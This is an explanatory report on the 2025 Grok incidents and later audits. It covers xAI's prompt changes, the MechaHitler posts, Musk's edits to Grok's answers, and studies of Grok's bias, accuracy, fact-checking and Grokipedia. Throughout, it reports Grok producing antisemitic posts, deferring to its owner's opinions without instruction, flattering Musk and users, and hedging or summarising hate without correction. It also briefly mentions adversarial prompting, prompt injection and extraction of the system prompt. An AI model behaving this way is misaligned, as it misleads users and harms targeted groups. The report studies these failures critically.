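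In the new prompt, xAI also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from "media and X users" are biased. The July 6 version had mentioned only the media. This change made sense if the problem was that Grok trusted what users wrote in X threads.

The answers about Jewish executives are a much bigger problem for xAI, whose apology covers only July 8. Grok gave them on July 5 or 6, at least a day before the update, so the revived instructions cannot have caused them. The Hollywood exchange had also started before the public prompt changed on Sunday evening. Either something else had already altered Grok's answers, or Grok was always capable of giving them and nobody had asked in quite that way.

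One candidate is a new model. 80,000 Hours says there was "decent evidence" that xAI had quietly deployed a reasoning model that weekend, and that this model wrote the MechaHitler posts. Other candidates are further fine-tuning, a change to the search system, or a prompt edit that xAI never published. xAI has not confirmed any of them. If it did replace the model and restore the old prompt within a few days, its ablations could still show that the prompt was necessary for the posts, but not that the previous model would have responded to it the same way.

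Willison noticed that xAI's published prompts do not include the line about telling it like it is, so they do not settle the matter. xAI might have stopped using the line before it began publishing prompts in May, which would fit its description of the instructions as "deprecated", or it might have used the line later without publishing it. Either way, outsiders have only xAI's account of which old instructions came back.

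Critics also objected that Grok had not always needed baiting. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) mentions that some Nazi references appeared unprompted. In the Steinberg exchange, the user asked who a woman was, and Grok brought up her surname on its own. Musk's first explanation, that users had manipulated an over-eager bot, does not explain this exchange very well. The July 12 account explains it better, since under that account Grok would pick up a theme from its surroundings and add to it, and whoever ran the troll account had chosen a Jewish-sounding name to provoke that reaction. But Grok still had to recognize the provocation, which it must have learned to do in training.

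### Was the model at fault?

xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" is probably true in the literal sense that the July 7 update changed code and not weights. It also tells us something useful. If the private Grok ran on the same weights, then those weights could produce Nelson Mandela or Hitler depending on the instructions, and xAI did not need to retrain the model to stop the outburst.

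In the ablations, xAI varied the prompt but not the model, so the results can't rule out that the weights contributed. Testing that would require giving the same eleven instructions and threads to Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and no such comparison is on the public record. If all four praised Hitler, Grok's posts would be due almost entirely to the instructions, but if only Grok did, they would be due in large part to its training.

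Mowshowitz was "very confident" that adding the line about politically incorrect claims to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything like the July 8 posts, so he presumed that fine-tuning had played a role. He also mentioned emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. But he wrote this three days before xAI disclosed the other instructions, which were much more provocative than that line.

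A former insider who had worked closely with Grok models told The Information, according to Futurism, that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but that the new version on X seemed to lack some basic controls that developers usually add after pretraining. Developers build many such controls into the weights through fine-tuning. If the source is right, the fault was partly in the model itself, which had not learned to refuse. This is one anonymous person's opinion, though it would explain why it took so little pushing to produce the posts.

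By 2025, the risk of chatbots producing hate speech was well known, as were some of the defenses. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised by Grok's posts. He said that developers train these models on unfiltered text from the internet and that the models do not precisely understand their system prompts. He added that chatbots had often produced hate speech before ChatGPT, most famously Microsoft's Tay, which Twitter users goaded into praising Hitler within a day of its release in 2016. OpenAI has since employed many people to remove toxic material from its training data.

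xAI's own remarks also point to the model. In its first statement on July 8, it spoke of updating the model "where training could be improved", which is an odd thing to offer if training had nothing to do with the problem. And within hours of switching @grok back on, Musk announced that he was giving up on fixing it through the system prompt, as 80,000 Hours recounts. He had spent several hours trying, and found it too hard to get rid of MechaHitler without making Grok "woke". If wording alone had been at fault, better wording should have been enough.

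The episode is weak evidence against Musk's theory that truth-seeking makes AI safe. Grok was not reporting unwelcome truths when it misidentified a stranger or disputed the number of Holocaust victims, and xAI did not find that the instruction to seek the truth caused the posts. The episode is much stronger evidence against treating that instruction as a safeguard. The revived prompt called Grok truth-seeking and listed truth-seeking among its "core beliefs", but a few rules about tone were enough to override both lines.

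### Turkey, Poland and the Pentagon

Governments responded within a day. On July 9 a Turkish court ordered a ban on Grok over the insults to Erdoğan and others, along with the removal of 50 posts, and the authorities blocked some access to Grok. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison, so this reaction had as much to do with Turkish speech law as with AI safety. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would report Grok to the European Commission, according to *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. He wanted an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on large online platforms, and acknowledged that it could end with a ban on X.

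In the United States, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, called Grok's behavior "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". The group had defended Musk earlier that year when many other Jewish organizations criticized him. Twenty members of Congress demanded an explanation. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X and a target of some of Grok's sexual posts, resigned on July 9 without giving a reason. The timing may be a coincidence, since her departure had reportedly been planned for months.

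xAI lost one government contract because of the posts, to provide Grok to employees of the General Services Administration, the agency that handles purchasing for the federal government. But about a week after July 8, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including xAI. Senator Chuck Schumer objected that the model that had called itself MechaHitler would now be used for national security. In August, xAI joined the other three companies in a program for civilian agencies. According to 80,000 Hours, officials had first planned to exclude xAI from both the military and the civilian deals, but its allies in the Trump administration intervened. Federal agencies can now pay 42 cents to use Grok for unclassified work until March 2027.

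## Musk's influence on what Grok says

Nobody knows who made the May edit or whether Musk had any part in it. Three weeks before Grok praised Hitler, Musk was already complaining in public that it gave wrong answers. His complaints in June and July 2025 are better evidence than the May edit of who decides what Grok treats as true, because he made them under his own name and several changes to Grok followed.

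### "Major fail"

On June 14, 2025, after the assassination of a Democratic state representative, Musk posted that "the far left is murderously violent". When a user asked Grok why the left was like that, it answered that political violence comes from all sides, according to The London Economic. Three days later, Grok told another user that the right had committed more political violence than the left since 2016. It warned that definitions vary and reporting may be biased, but said right-wing attacks accounted for most deadly incidents. Musk replied, "Major fail, as this is objectively false. Grok is parroting legacy media," and added that he was working on it (Gizmodo reproduced the exchange).

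Gold pointed out in *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot* that Grok's sources included the Department of Homeland Security. NPR reported that right-wing violence has been the more frequent and deadlier kind since at least 2001. Musk gave no figures of his own in his reply.

Musk complained again just after Grok 4 launched on July 9. The Daily Beast's *Musk Is Already Raging at His 'Idiotic' New-and-Improved AI Chatbot* recounts that Grok had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called this an idiotic response and said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, which WBUR (2025) noted is one of Musk's concerns.

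People can check Grok's answer about political violence by counting killings, but the answer to what most threatens a civilization depends on what somebody values and how far ahead they look. Changing Grok's answer from misinformation to fertility therefore replaced one opinion with another, Musk's, rather than correcting an error.

### A plan to rewrite human knowledge

Musk also wanted to change Grok's training data, not only single answers. Within days of the June exchange, he wrote that xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and would then retrain on the result. His reason, quoted by Axios, was that there is "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data." At that time he also asked X users for the "divisive facts" to train Grok on, and some of the replies contained Holocaust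 denial.

The plan follows from his older argument that a model trained on the internet learns popular errors. But the model doing the correcting would have learned from the same garbage, and even a good corrector can do harm when most of what it reads is true. Suppose that a library contains 10,000 statements, of which 500 are false. The model catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly "corrects" only 5% of the true ones:

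false statements fixed = 0.90 × 500 = 450

true statements spoiled = 0.05 × 9,500 = 475

The library now has 525 false statements, 25 more than before. These numbers are invented, and a better model would leave fewer false statements. But somebody has to check the corrections against something other than the model's own output, and Musk did not say what that would be.

VentureBeat reported that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called the plan "straight out of 1984". In October 2025, Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia of articles written by Grok, which looks like a partial version of the plan.

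### The same questions under different prompts

In September 2025, The New York Times published the most systematic study of how Grok's politics had changed that summer. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. They asked the questions repeatedly, using the different system prompts xAI had used over the preceding months, and collected thousands of answers. Because only the prompt varied, the results are much better evidence than screenshots.

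The clearest example was the question of whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, which included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, it gave Musk's answer, that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents". This was a full reversal only in comparison with @grok's replies to people on X in June, in which it had blamed the right.

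That mismatch also shows a limit of the method, because the API test left out the X threads and any instructions xAI had not published.

By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, and about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). If that means 21 questions moved right and 14 moved left, the difference could be due to chance. A fair coin tossed 35 times will land heads at least 21 times in about one of every six trials. The individual answers and the timing of the edits are better evidence of Musk's influence than the total.

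xAI edited the prompt several times that month:

| Prompt | What xAI changed | What happened to the answers |
|---|---|---|
| July 6 | Allowed politically incorrect claims | Blamed the left for more violence |
| After the July 8 posts | Withdrew that permission | Moved sharply left |
| July 11 | Told Grok to be more independent and not to "blindly trust" mainstream media | Moved right again |
| July 15 | Restored the permission | The July 8 retreat was over |

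heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that xAI hurriedly moved Grok to the left after the Hitler posts. In another of the Times' examples, Grok said on July 8 that there were "potentially infinite" genders, and on July 11 it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were scientifically only two. If the July 8 answer came from the version xAI had moved left, the contrast makes Grok's usual drift look larger than it was.

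The Times also tested a version for businesses that runs without these instructions, which it called "Unprompted Grok". Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concluded that the slant of the public Grok was a deliberate editorial choice. The result suggests that the conservative answers came from the prompt and not the weights. But Musk could fairly object to the word "neutral", since he was trying to stop Grok from resembling those chatbots. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025), the Times itself cited studies in which most major chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, lean left.

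### Looking up Musk's opinion

In the days after Grok 4's release, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering a contested question. This behavior did not come from any known instruction.

Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt. He asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and told it to answer in one word. In its visible reasoning, Grok first said that it had no personal opinions but was "built to seek truth". It then searched X for Musk's posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas", commenting that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel".

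Jeremy Howard, the data scientist who had drawn Willison's attention to this, asked Grok about the same conflict. He found that 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views (MacRumors, *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics*, 2025). When Howard asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok looked at polls and then at Musk's posts, and noted that his latest ones did not mention the election. The news agency AFP asked whether we should colonize Mars, and Grok first looked up Musk's recent posts on the subject, then gave his opinion as its main answer (SpaceDaily). Grok did not look up Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango.

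The behavior was inconsistent. Another user's Grok searched for its own past statements on the Middle East, found none on X, read 40 web pages and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support", Grok exceeded the one-word limit, running five searches and producing a table of arguments for both sides.

Willison got Grok to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. His best guess was that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. He thought there was a good chance nobody had intended this.

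xAI gave much the same account on July 15. Asked "What do you think?", the company said, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, but that as xAI's product it should see what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". This is plausible, and it is how a press officer behaves. It fits the Mars question less well, since AFP had not asked for Grok's own view.

xAI's first response, two days earlier, had been a note in the prompt admitting that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promising a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). On July 15 it added a line requiring that answers come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

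Grok's prompt apparently still had a similar line seven months later. A programmer who goes by elifuzz keeps an unofficial collection of chatbot prompts, and the copy for Grok 4.2, dated February 17, 2026, instructs the model not to search for or rely on Musk's beliefs when someone asks its opinion on a contentious political topic. The line covers only topics that "do not require search". xAI may have kept it as a precaution after fixing the model, or the model may still have needed it.

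Grok's habit of deferring to Musk is better evidence about his theory than the prompt edits are. An edit shows what somebody at xAI wanted on a particular day, but Grok deferred without being told to, so the disposition must have come from training. It also did so while describing itself as a seeker of truth. In Grok's favor, any user could read the reasoning in which it deferred, and most of the examples asked for opinions, where there may be no fact to find.

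The habit could also explain the fertility answer, even if no one edited the prompt. Grok could have looked up Musk's posts and found his views on birth rates or his complaint about its first answer.

### Fitter than LeBron James

In November 2025, around the release of Grok 4.1, Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly. It ranked him above the basketball player LeBron James in "holistic fitness", wrote that he could beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match and put his intellect alongside Leonardo da Vinci's and Isaac Newton's. Users then competed to find the silliest contest that Grok would award to Musk. In one reply, Grok wrote that he would have risen from the dead faster than Jesus.

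On November 20, Musk wrote that Grok had been "unfortunately manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me". Adversarial prompting means wording a request so that a model does something its makers did not want. This probably explains the answer about resurrection, a subject people are unlikely to ask about sincerely. But The Daily Beast pointed out that many other questions were open-ended. After Musk's post, a user asked Grok how Musk compared with everyone else in the world. The Independent described the answer as more muted, but Grok still placed him among the top ten minds in history.

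Swapping the names would be an easy way to test his explanation. A tester could ask Grok whether Jeff Bezos is fitter than LeBron James, and whether Taylor Swift could beat Mike Tyson. If Grok picks Bezos and Swift as well, it is giving whatever answer the user seems to want, which is ordinary sycophancy. If it does this only for Musk, it is being sycophantic toward its owner.

The July line about independent analysis did not prevent this. It was an instruction not to borrow Musk's beliefs, but Musk had not claimed to be fitter than LeBron James, and he publicly made fun of the idea.

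### When Grok contradicts Musk

Despite these episodes, Grok has criticized or contradicted Musk several times. OECD's *Grok AI Labels Elon Musk a Major Misinformation Spreader* (2024) reports that in November 2024 Grok named him as a leading spreader of misinformation, citing his false claims about elections and health. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) asked it why it thought Musk was a bad person, and it gave a long list that included working conditions at Tesla and his settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A month later, it told Fortune that he amplifies disinformation. In April, it rejected his claims about "white genocide", and both of the answers he complained about that summer had also contradicted him.

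These cases are strong evidence that Musk does not closely control Grok. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Musk wants to control the chatbot, but that it criticizes him and his positions every day. If xAI only wanted Grok to repeat Musk's views, it could filter out any criticism of him, and it evidently hasn't done that.

Grok's criticisms of Musk are weaker evidence that it is independent, and they don't by themselves show that it seeks the truth. Fortune's January question assumed that Musk was a bad person, so a model that tends to agree with users would supply the reasons. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Grok made false accusations against Musk, which its own output attributed to a prompt injection (text planted in a model's input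 to steer it).

Gizmodo collected replies in which Grok also told users that xAI "tried to train me to appeal to the right" but that its focus on truth got in the way. These replies are weak evidence of how xAI trained Grok, because Grok can't remember its training and could easily have picked the story up from posts and articles about itself.

In the most recent case, on November 8, 2026, Musk tagged Grok under a meme about slavery and asked if it was true. According to *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026), the meme played down the Atlantic slave trade and repeated racist myths about slavery in Africa. Grok told Musk the meme was "mostly accurate". But when another user asked whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account, Grok said yes and quoted posts in which the account's owner wrote that being called a Nazi "feels like a compliment" and that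 "Nazis are sounding better by the day". Grok added that Musk had replied to and shared the account's posts several times before.

The second answer was specific, supported by evidence and embarrassing to Grok's owner, as one would hope from a truth-seeking chatbot. But Musk and his critic each got the answer they seemed to be looking for. Grok may have honestly judged two separate questions on their merits, or it may have been pleasing whoever was asking. The two replies are consistent with either explanation.

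### Correcting a bias or replacing an authority

Musk's supporters can reasonably argue that he was correcting a bias. Chatbots tend to lean left, which researchers attribute partly to the training data and partly to fine-tuning that rewards kind and fair answers. Soon after Grok's launch in 2023, a researcher's political test placed it slightly to the left of ChatGPT, and Musk promised to move it closer to neutral. Platformer noted that he has since shared research placing Grok nearer the center than its rivals. If a model starts out biased, a developer who wants accuracy has to push it the other way, and critics on the side it moves away from will call that manipulation.

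The other interpretation is that Grok began deferring to Musk after he told it to stop deferring to the media. The new answers matched his particular concerns, and heise online notes that Grok sometimes seemed to adopt his wording soon after he promised a fix.

Many of the examples people argue about can't decide between these, because both predict that Grok will move toward Musk whenever he is right. The informative cases are factual questions on which he is wrong:

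| | Where Musk is right | Where Musk is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| xAI is correcting a bias | Grok moves toward Musk | Grok stays with the evidence |
| Musk is the new authority | Grok moves toward Musk | Grok moves toward Musk |

The question about political violence belongs in the right-hand column if the government figures are sound, and Grok's answer to it moved toward Musk's view. This is the best single piece of evidence for the second reading, but it is only one question, and the Times tested it on prompts that xAI replaced long ago. Against that reading, xAI told Grok in July 2025 to stop relying on Musk's beliefs. A company that wanted Musk to be the authority would have had no reason to do this except to avoid embarrassment.

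Both readings can also be true at once. Suppose Grok gives 100 wrong answers, 50 that favor the left and 50 that favor the right. Musk complains about the ones that annoy him, and xAI fixes 40 of the 50 that favor the left. Each fix corrects a real error, so the total falls from 100 to 60. But 50 of the remaining 60 favor the right, so Grok has become more accurate and more biased. This could happen without Musk lying, as long as xAI gave his complaints priority.

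To prevent it, xAI would have to search as hard for the errors Musk likes as for the ones he dislikes, using questions that someone else chose before seeing Grok's answers.

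## Audits of Grok's accuracy and bias

Researchers outside xAI have been testing Grok since 2023. Unlike people who share screenshots, they usually choose their questions or sampling method before they see the answers. Grok's results vary widely. One version was better than any rival at admitting ignorance, but Grok came last by a wide margin in a test on antisemitism.

### Knowing things and admitting ignorance

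The AA-Omniscience test checks how much a model knows and what it does when it doesn't know an answer. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that independently compares AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions that a language model wrote from academic and industry sources, in fields such as law, health and software engineering, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

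In an ordinary exam, a student who has no idea loses nothing by guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed their test to punish this. A model gets 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer, and its net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

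The rate's denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly, so a model that answers few questions correctly can still have an excellent rate if it declines to answer the others.

When the first version of the test came out in November 2025, Grok 4 had the third-best net score, behind Claude 4.1 Opus and GPT-5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). It was also the most accurate model until Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat it by 14 points later that month, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In spring 2026, Grok 4.20 set a record-low hallucination rate of 22%, and an updated version reduced it to 17%, the lowest of any model Artificial Analysis had tested. The Decoder noted that Grok 4.20 trailed the leading laboratories' models in overall performance. It had less knowledge than those models but more readily acknowledged when it lacked an answer, which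 is what one would hope for from a truth-seeking model.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which drops questions that had become too easy. Grok 4.6, released in August, got 46% right with a hallucination rate of 40%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*. The table compares it with two leading rivals, using data from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some figures are published and the rest are calculated from them, so the rows may not add up to exactly 100.

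| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 46 | 21 | 32 | 25 | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 11% |

Grok and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 give about the same number of wrong answers, but Claude gives far more right ones. When Grok can't answer correctly, it is more likely than Claude to respond that it doesn't have the answer. Gemini 4 Carbon gives more right answers than Grok and about a quarter as many wrong ones.

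Grok 4.6 also seems to guess more than Grok 4.20 did. The new set of questions probably isn't the main reason, because dropping easy questions lowers a model's accuracy but should have little effect on its hallucination rate, which counts only questions the model failed to answer correctly. Between the two releases, xAI concentrated on coding and office work, which may have made Grok less cautious.

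The newest model, Grok 4.7, has a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning, so its results could differ. SpaceXAI's published results table for it doesn't include a test of whether the model admits ignorance. The closest test to one of factual reliability is a clinical reasoning benchmark, on which Grok's score rose from 48.5% to 56.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5% and Fable 5.1 62.1%.

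A company could cheat on AA-Omniscience by training on its 600 public questions, but there is little sign of this in general. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points. The test's more important weakness is that its questions all have short, agreed answers.

### Two questions about one vaccine

The United States first licensed the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, in 1971. Large studies have found no link between the vaccine and autism, but many people online insist that there is one.

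Suppose that a model has 12 sources for each question. All 12 give the same date. On autism, nine are health agencies and large studies that found no link, and three are websites that claim one. If the model gives each of the nine a weight of *a* and each of the three a weight of *b*, the share of the weight behind "no link" is

9*a* ÷ (9*a* + 3*b*)

Three models that weigh the sources differently would come out like this:

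| How the model weighs its sources | Weight behind "1971" | Weight behind "no link" |
|---|---|---|
| All count equally | 100% | 75% |
| Agencies and studies count ten times as much | 100% | 97% |
| Agencies and studies count a tenth as much | 100% | 23% |

All three models give the correct date on the first question, so a quiz of similar questions can't distinguish between them. A worried parent who asked the last model the second question would get the answer that the vaccine probably causes autism.

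A language model's training, prompts and search tools all affect which sources it relies on, though it doesn't literally count votes. xAI has at various times told Grok not to defer blindly to mainstream authority. That could be good advice when the authorities are wrong, as in Musk's example of the sun going around the Earth, where the second model in the table would be confidently mistaken. Deciding which sources to trust is a large part of seeking the truth. AA-Omniscience hardly tests this, because its questions come from sources its makers already trusted.

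A better test would mix questions on which official bodies are right with questions on which they turned out to be wrong. Accuracy scores also can't cover contested questions that have no factual answer, such as whether abortion should be legal.

### "@grok, is this true?"

People on X constantly ask Grok to check contested claims. A 2026 study by Renault and colleagues counted more than 1.5 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, according to Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026). The people who asked Grok leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic.

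Renault and colleagues also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok 3's verdicts matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. With so few posts, the 1.4-point gap could easily be chance, so on this measure Grok agreed with the professionals about as often as they agreed with each other.

This is one of Grok's best results in any audit, but agreement rates treat all disagreements alike. Two fact-checkers differing over whether a post is "false" or merely "misleading" counts the same as Grok accepting a fabricated video as real.

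Wack and Warren studied a larger and more recent sample. They took a random tenth of the replies from January and February 2026 in which users tagged @grok and wrote a phrase such as "is this true". Removing deleted posts and replies within threads left 36,675 requests. Their data included who asked, when and about which post, but not which version of Grok answered. They had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sort Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined. Two people also sorted 100 of the answers. Each agreed with Claude on 74% of them, and they agreed with each other on 84%. Nearly all the disagreements were over what counted as "mixed".

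Grok gave a clear true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and rated 51.4% of them true, so it was not simply agreeing with every post. To check whether the verdicts were right, Wack and Warren compared a sample with answers from Perplexity, which searches the web before answering. Among the clear verdicts that Perplexity could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of Grok's "false" ones, or 291 of 355 overall. At least one of the bots was presumably wrong in the other 64 cases, and both could be wrong where they agreed, since they may have relied on the same inaccurate article.

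Perplexity also judged 100 of 167 claims accurate when Grok had given a mixed verdict. Grok may hedge too much about true claims, although Claude's tendency to label answers "mixed" probably accounts for some of these cases.

Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% mentioned reports or searches without identifying them, and the remaining 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. People who ask Grok about a post they doubt therefore usually get no specific source they can check.

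X has another fact-checking system, Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections and other volunteers rate them. Among the posts that Grok judged accurate, fewer than 2% displayed a note calling them misleading. This is weak support for Grok, because nearly 90% of those posts had no note of any kind. X also never displays notes saying that a post is accurate, so volunteers can't publicly confirm Grok's "true" verdicts. *Asking Grok* (2026) likewise found that the two systems mostly cover different posts.

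Wack and Warren counted about thirty Grok answers for every post with a displayed note. Grok's verdict is therefore the only check X provides on most of the posts people ask about.

### Politics, propaganda and antisemitism

The researcher David Rozado ran the December 2023 test that placed Grok slightly to the left of ChatGPT, using the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed". The result is useful mainly for showing that Grok did not start out conservative. The questionnaire forces a model to agree or disagree, which it might not do in conversation, and most of the statements have no factually correct answer. Such results also date quickly, as The New York Times showed in 2025 when it shifted Grok's political answers by changing only the prompt.

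Two later audits covered extremism and propaganda. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, tested how often chatbots cite Russian state sources about the war in Ukraine (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). Its researchers wrote 15 questions on five topics, translated them from English into four other languages and put them to Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, which produced 300 answers. One third of the questions were neutral. Another third were slanted in Russia's favor, such as "Why is Ukraine refusing to end the war?" In the rest, which the institute called malicious, the user usually posed as a journalist and demanded material to support a pro-Russian claim.

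About 18% of the answers cited Russian state media or other sources attributed to the Russian state. The rate was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for malicious ones. ChatGPT cited the most such sources, and Gemini the fewest. Grok had the worst result on Ukrainian military recruitment, citing such sources in 40% of its answers, but it cited none on war crimes or refugees.

Grok also cited roughly the same number of Russian sources however the question was worded, while ChatGPT cited nearly three times as many for malicious questions as for neutral ones. In this test, Grok did better than ChatGPT at not tailoring its sources to what the user seemed to want.

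However, each chatbot answered only about 15 questions per topic, so Grok's 40% is about six answers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 68%. Citing a source also does not mean endorsing it. But the count may understate Grok's use of pro-Russian sources, because the institute did not count influencers as state sources. Grok was the only one of the four chatbots to cite individual posts on X, and some came from pro-Russian influencers who often amplify RT, the Russian state broadcaster.

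The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) ran a much larger test between August and October 2025, soon after Grok 4 came out. It held 4,181 chats with each of six models, and Particle.news' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* gives the overall scores:

- Claude: 80
- ChatGPT: 57
- DeepSeek: 50
- Gemini: 49
- Llama (Meta): 31
- Grok: 21

People and AI models graded the answers, which covered 37 sub-categories, according to The Australian Jewish News' *AI models struggle to detect antisemitism*.

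Ground News' *ADL finds Grok is the worst AI chatbot at countering antisemitism* reports that Grok detected bias at high rates when the ADL asked survey-style questions but scored zero on some other parts of the test, including longer conversations, document summaries and image interpretation.

This pattern suggests that ignorance was not the main problem. Suppose a user pastes in a pamphlet claiming that Jews secretly run the banks and asks for a summary. Grok may well know the claim is false, and would say so if asked, yet summarize the pamphlet faithfully without comment. The summary would be accurate but leave the lie uncorrected. Grok may also just be worse than its rivals at reading images or keeping track of a long conversation.

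The ADL was measuring harmlessness as much as accuracy, since it wanted models to counter hateful claims as well as recognize them. Its index also covers anti-Zionism (Swindle, 2026, *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*), and people disagree sharply about when opposition to Zionism is antisemitic. Somebody who rejects the ADL's view should put less weight on the total score. But the 59-point gap between Claude and Grok is hard to attribute to definitions alone, and definitions don't explain why Grok did so much better in one format than in others.

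None of these three audits tested Grok 4.5 or any later model. xAI may have fixed some of the faults they found, or introduced new ones.

### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Grok writes and edits, launched on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles and had more than 6 million by August 2026. Anyone can compare its entries with Wikipedia's to see how Grok handles sources across a wide range of subjects.

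The first version of Grokipedia borrowed heavily from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia's articles were longer and had many more citations, but that the sources ranged from good to very bad and that Grokipedia seemed to have dropped most of Wikipedia's restrictions on sources. Some articles cited conversations with Grok. Those citations add no evidence, because Grok produced both the article and the source, and they are an early example of the problem with training a model on text it has corrected.

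DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, quotes a finding that nearly 22% of Grokipedia's articles rely on "blacklisted" sources, compared with 2.0% of Wikipedia's. Longer articles have more chances to include a bad source, so part of the gap could come from length. But if "rely on" means citing at least one such source, length alone would explain the gap only if Grokipedia's articles had about twelve times as many citations as Wikipedia's:

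log(1 − 0.22) ÷ log(1 − 0.02) ≈ 12

A fairer objection is that Wikipedia will look good when researchers judge it by standards its own editors helped set. *What did Elon change?* acknowledges that its source ratings are incomplete and only rough proxies for quality.

DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown University, also looked at the entry on vaccines and autism. She wrote that it gave prominence to discredited people with retracted papers and left unclear whether vaccines cause autism. Grokipedia is a real case of the problem in the vaccine example above, because its many citations are poorly weighted by reliability. DiResta has a personal reason to dislike Grokipedia, whose original entry about her falsely stated that her team had censored 22 million tweets.

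The evidence suggests that Grokipedia's political slant is milder than its reputation. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared 1,394 pairs of articles and reviewed two earlier studies, of 6 and 395 pairs. The earlier studies found that both encyclopedias mostly frame subjects in left-leaning ways, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. Other research in the review found that the encyclopedias differ most on political and controversial subjects, where Grokipedia also uses more unreliable sources.

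Musk's supporters could again say that xAI is correcting a bias. That argument would be much stronger if Grokipedia had moved toward the middle by using better sources, but studies of its citations suggest that its sources are worse.

Then Grokipedia stopped changing. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that readers' suggested corrections had been waiting for more than six weeks, although decisions had once taken about three minutes. They wondered at first if Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they suggested adding a harmless fact, that SpaceX had gone public in June. Other users had already suggested it, and their requests were still waiting too.

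The two researchers then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions in the previous three months. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 and found no changes to the text. The pages were not a random sample of the site's 6 million, but the unchanged text and the undecided edits together are strong evidence that editing had stalled. The record of past decisions had also become unreliable, because a mass rewrite in March apparently caused the site to relabel many accepted edits as "rejected", even where the new text was still in the article.

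The freeze has since ended. On September 30, CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok was rechecking some entries and processing readers' suggestions again.

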